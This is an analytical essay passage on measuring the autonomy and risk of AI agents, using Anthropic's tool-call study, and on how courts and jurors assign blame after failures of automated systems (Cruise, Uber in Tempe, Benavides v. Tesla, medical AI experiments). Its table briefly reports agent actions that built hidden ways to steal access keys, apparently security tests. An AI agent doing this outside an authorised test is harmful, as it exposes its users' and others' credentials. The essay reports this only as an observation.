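Nobody has an equivalent of crash rates or interval cancers for AI agents, because agents do too many different things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at what agents were doing and how much harm a mistake might cause. It covered a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions such as running a piece of code or sending a message) made through the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude.

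Claude gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. For risk, 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. For autonomy, a low score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups at the extremes:

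| What the agents did | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moved containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Built hidden ways to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Risk was mostly low across the groups, while autonomy varied widely, and few groups scored high on both. An agent's autonomy was therefore a poor guide to how much damage its mistakes could do. For example, sending a meeting reminder is harmless no matter how independently the agent does it.

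The risk score corresponds to severity in the formula. It leaves out how often the agents made mistakes and how often someone caught them, so the study can't show whether the more autonomous agents did more harm. The score of 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency also seems far too low if the money was real, but Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed the trades. It suspects that many of the riskiest actions, including the theft of keys, were security tests.

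Anthropic followed whole sessions in Claude Code and found that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

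That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of how closely users watch. Users interrupted to give Claude corrections or missing technical context in about a third of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also have had harder projects that needed more discussion. As The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, even they left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The study also did not count errors that users failed to notice, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of errors users caught.

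Within Anthropic, more autonomy went along with better results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models improved in those months, and when models improve, autonomy can rise while errors fall. But a task can succeed and still cause damage along the way, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

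The study has other limits. It covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before Claude Code stopped asking most subscribers for approval by default. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the result before relying on it. Anthropic saw each outside call separately, so steps that were harmless individually but dangerous together would have looked harmless. A customer's employee might also have checked the work later without the check appearing in Anthropic's data.

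### When nobody can stop it

Some researchers think all this misses the main danger. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk increases with autonomy, a position Feng and colleagues cite. Even a careless reviewer stops some errors, but with no reviewer, a rare error that any person would have recognised goes through.

A driverless Cruise car made such an error in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the Cruise car's path, and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the correct response was to pull over, so the car drove on with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Streetsblog SF, 2026).

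Pulling over is normally the safe choice, but a human driver who had just felt the car hit somebody would almost certainly have stayed where they were. The rest of the fleet ran the same software, so other cars could have made the same mistake. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and never resumed its driverless service. A human driver's mistake doesn't spread to a thousand other drivers in this way, though a fleet is also quicker to correct.

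Speed can be as dangerous as a missing check. On 1 August 2012, faulty automated trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The software did not use AI, but an AI agent with a brokerage account could do the same.

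Even an inattentive human would have limited that loss. A clerk who spends four seconds approving each order can approve only 900 an hour, so a faulty system would do far less damage before somebody noticed the total. This is a good argument for slowing systems down, but a weaker one for human approval. A cap on the number or value of orders would have worked better and wouldn't depend on anyone paying attention.

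The Cruise crash shows that an average can hide a kind of error that people rarely make. It does not show that driverless cars are more dangerous on average, but Waymo's lower crash rate does not make such a crash acceptable either. A company that removes its last human check should therefore look specifically for errors that people rarely make, because there may be too few of them to notice in a good overall record.

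### What predicts harm better than the level

The level of autonomy is a useful guide to harm when the system and its task stay the same and the only change is whether a capable person checks the work. In Utah's trial of prescription renewals, moving from the first phase to the third would remove most of the physicians' reviews and leave the software unchanged. The risk to patients should then rise, unless the physicians had been catching no errors. A company makes a similar change when it takes the safety driver out of a test car.

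When comparing systems, it is more useful to know whether their actions can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its study, or about 8,000 in the sample, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked for approval only before irreversible actions, its user would see eight requests per thousand actions, which is few enough to read properly. Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval for every action. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment with the testers suggests that the advice is right.

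Permissions limit how severe an error can be. An agent that needs approval for each step but can delete a company's customer database could still destroy it if someone carelessly approves the deletion. An agent that runs unsupervised all night and can only read public web pages may waste a lot of money on computing, but it can't delete anything. An employer can also check an agent's permissions before it starts work, whereas learning its error rate may take months.

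A rare error happens more often in a system that takes more actions. If one action in 100,000 is a harmful mistake, an agent that takes 100 actions a day makes about one such mistake every three years, while a service that takes a million actions a day makes about ten a day, regardless of either system's level of autonomy.

The case for these three measures rests mostly on reasoning about how errors do damage, because there is so little data on actual harm from agents. Car insurers have far more data and are still cautious. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an American trade group, wants credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses from automated cars, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently. Waymo and Cruise had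 the same SAE level, so an insurer that set its prices by level alone would have charged them the same.

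## Where courts, jurors and the public place the blame

An insurer can price robotaxi journeys by their crash record, but after a death people also want to know who was at fault. Prosecutors, jurors and journalists can reach different answers, and none of them has to follow the role a manual or job description assigned. In the two best-known road cases, the person at the wheel took most of the blame, while the company either settled or faced a huge damages award.

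### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator is blamed despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

Air France Flight 447 is one of Elish's main examples. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which needs those readings, handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots and paid much less attention to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the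 other was doing.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A Level 3 car could create the same problem if the rules define a good takeover request as one that lasts ten seconds, because a driver who needs twelve would be at fault by definition.

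Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act.

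These cases show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. They also concern public perceptions of blame more than legal liability. The pilots of Flight 447 did make a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to correct it. The complaint is that they were blamed too much, which is harder to prove than that they were innocent.

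### The safety driver in Tempe

When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within about a week, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled automatic braking to keep the car from behaving erratically, and relied on the safety driver, Vasquez, to step in. The NTSB concluded that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks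 poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does the work.

In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but said the police should investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

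Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona. Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime, although other people had decided to switch off the braking and to put one person alone in the car for hours.

The car's level of automation made no visible difference to this outcome. The duty that mattered in court came from Vasquez's job as the backup driver. NHPR's story calls the car "fully autonomous" in the same sentence that reports Vasquez's guilty plea. A test driver does not lower a prototype's SAE level, so someone going by the level alone might conclude that nobody needed to watch the road.

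### The Tesla verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide the fault between a driver and the car's manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

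Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so McGee was still the driver. Benavides's family and Angulo nevertheless argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads of that kind;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

According to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, which left 67% for McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant.

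Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), an American business federation, lists the appeal as pending on its case page. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, but according to Electrek, its sponsor can reintroduce it.

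The best argument for Tesla is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that everyone knew a driver had to keep monitoring Autopilot. The accelerator argument is a strong answer to the claim about braking but a weaker one to the other two claims, because McGee might have driven differently before he reached the intersection if the car had refused to run Autopilot on that road or had detected that he was looking down.

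It is also doubtful that everyone knew the driver's role. In a 2016 promotional video, Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the court discussed this video before the trial, and that the footage later turned out to be staged. Tesla's manuals and marketing therefore described the driver's role differently, and a jury could reasonably hold the company to both descriptions.

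Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company could behave very badly and still cause less than half the harm. Whether Tesla behaved that badly is a question for the appeal.

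If the verdict stands, it will show that calling a human the "driver" can put most of the fault on that person without protecting the manufacturer. McGee would not have qualified for Britain's user-in-charge immunity either, because his car needed a driver who was paying attention.

### When the driver and the car both fail

Psychologists have tested whether people blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) asked Americans about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the main experiments, each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver meant to correct the primary driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale and, in most experiments, also rated how much each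 driver had caused the death.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, with the primary driver staying on a deadly course and the secondary driver failing to intervene, participants blamed the human more in all five experiments, though the size of the difference varied a great deal.

| Experiment | Participants in the comparison | Extra points of blame for the human |
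|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 online workers | 16.9 |
| 2. Short descriptions, different comparison cars | 382 online workers | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 online workers | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 people | 10.7 |
| 5. Realistic newspaper articles | 2,000 people, nationally representative | 2.6 |

The last result deserves the most weight because its sample was the largest and the most like the American public. The 2.6-point difference is statistically clear but small compared with the roughly 66 points participants gave the machine. Awad and Levine rightly emphasise that the direction was the same every time and in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but quoting the 17-point difference as a measure of public opinion overstates the gap.

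The driver's assigned role had an even less consistent effect on blame. The secondary driver, who had the last chance to prevent the death, got slightly less blame than the primary driver in some experiments and slightly more in others. So people did not simply blame whoever was assigned to drive or whoever was assigned to check.

In the second experiment, participants gave a fully automated car 75.6 points. When a human was supposed to be monitoring the same kind of car and also failed, the car's score fell to 59.5, although it had made the same mistake. The drop might be smaller in a representative sample, but it suggests that a company can reduce the blame its product receives by putting a nominal human monitor in the driver's seat.

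Awad and Levine predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases, and argued for federal safety rules instead. The Tesla verdict only partly fits this prediction. The jury assigned the human driver twice as much fault as the company, but $243 million is not a lenient award. The jury's percentages also differ from the study's blame ratings because they must add up to 100, whereas a participant could give both drivers 90 points.

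People may blame even a passenger. *Not in Control, but Liable?* compared people's judgements of passengers in driverless cars and in ordinary taxis after the same kind of accident. Neither group controlled the vehicle, but participants held the passengers in driverless cars more responsible, apparently because they expected those passengers to foresee the risks of using one. The classification "passenger" is therefore clearer to SAE and legislators than to the public.

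### Doctors who disagree with the AI

Unlike a driver, a doctor may have the AI's advice used as evidence against them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would use such advice. They showed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario, and participants judged the doctor's liability.

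When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. In every scenario the AI only gave advice, but that advice still affected how participants judged the doctor's decision.

These findings concern lay jurors, who decide malpractice cases in the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that court-appointed experts determine liability in some other countries. An expert who knows how often such systems are wrong might give their advice less weight.

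In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults whether they would side with a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

| What the AI found | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
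| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for missing something the AI had flagged. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often the AI's alerts were wrong brought the 73% down to about 49%.

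There is good reason to blame a radiologist more after an alert, because a careful doctor would look again at the area it marked. But an alert's value depends on how often the software raises false alarms. A doctor who has dismissed nine false alerts that morning has less reason to trust the tenth. The researchers told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that patients might have unrealistically high expectations of AI, which could explain the harsher judgement.

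Together these results could push doctors to agree with the software. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alert spares the patient unnecessary tests and will probably never hear about it again, but one who wrongly rejects a true alert may see the alert presented in court. Doctors already tend to follow wrong suggestions, and fear of lawsuits could make this tendency worse.

The workflow also affects blame. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist who had used AI. They sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the scan once than when there had been a double reading, according to AJMC (2026). Penn State, where one of the researchers works, reports more broadly that how a doctor uses AI affects how people see the doctor's liability. This is encouraging because a second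 reading is a real check, not just a better job title. Hospitals should still find out whether double reading catches more errors, because jurors' approval does not show that it helps patients.

None of these medical studies cleanly compares the same AI as a tool, an adviser and a decision-maker. The *Nature Health* experiment varies the workflow, and the other two vary the advice or the doctor's response. They show that how much blame a doctor receives depends on the AI's output, but not how much blame would shift to the developer if the software made the decision.

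### Invented cases and real ones

Participants in these experiments are given facts that the parties in real cases spend years disputing. Awad and Levine's descriptions state that both drivers made a mistake, whereas the *Benavides* jury had to decide whether Tesla had made one. Participants also don't hear expert witnesses, see a company's internal emails or spend days deliberating as a jury. Experiments are a good way to show that one detail, such as an AI alert, changes people's judgement when everything else stays the same, but they cannot predict what a jury will award.

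Verdicts concern real harm and real evidence, but the few disputes that reach a verdict are not a fair sample. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 that parties tend to settle when both can see who would win, so trials contain an unusual number of close cases. In DOTmed's account of the medical study, Tobia says that many cases like the one studied would never reach a jury.

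Tesla rejected an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. If it had accepted, there would be no verdict showing how a jury divided the fault. Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, and it has settled other cases, including the one in Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Counting only trials therefore misses some cases in which Tesla paid, though a settlement is not necessarily an admission of fault, because companies may pay to avoid publicity and legal fees.

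In the Uber case, the company settled and Vasquez accepted a plea agreement, so no jury decided whether she should bear more of the blame than the people who designed the test. A plea also reflects the risk of a longer sentence, so it is weak evidence of what a trial would have found.

Courts have issued hardly any verdicts on AI in medicine yet. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. These notes would help a court and could protect a doctor who had a good reason to disagree with the AI.

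The kind of legal case also affects who gets the blame. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and it is much easier to prove that one person watched a television show than that a company's many small decisions amounted to a crime. A civil court can divide fault by percentage, and claimants have a strong reason to sue the party with money. When there is no employee between the system and the customer, as with Air Canada's chatbot, the company can blame only the customer or the software.

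### When the person really was at fault

Critics of the moral crumple zone can reply that people at the controls sometimes deserve the blame. In one case, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. In July 2026, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If the driver did so carelessly, blaming the software just because it had been on would be as unfair as blaming a pilot for a frozen sensor. If the pedals were confusing or the driver fell ill, the driver may not be to blame either.

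The reply is right, and Elish's idea does not contradict it, since Elish says that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. A scapegoat takes the blame for other people's failures. Somebody in a moral crumple zone may have failed too, but takes the blame for the whole system. The difficulty is to tell when blame has gone beyond what the person did. It is fair to blame an operator if:

- they knew about the duty and could refuse or stop the task without being punished for it;
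- a careful person with the same information, time and workload would probably have prevented the harm;
- the company had not encouraged the neglect or knowingly tolerated it;
- investigators examined the people who designed and managed the system as seriously as they examined the operator.

Vasquez does not escape blame on the most important of these. Watching the road was her whole job, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so a conviction was defensible. But Uber knew that long, uneventful drives make people inattentive, and it supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors could have treated her neglect as partly a result of the company's choices. The case looks like scapegoating because only she was held criminally responsible.

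McGee also had a clear duty, and he plainly neglected it by searching for a phone while driving at 62 mph. The jury still examined what Tesla had built and how the company had described it. This was a better way to reach a judgement, whatever the appeal court decides about the damages, because blaming the driver did not end the inquiry into the manufacturer.

The second condition is the easiest to test, because a company can plant errors and count how many its staff catch. If nine out of ten colleagues caught the same error under the same conditions, the employee who missed it would need a good explanation. A court could ask the company for those figures, and a company that had never measured them would struggle to argue that the employee should have noticed the error.
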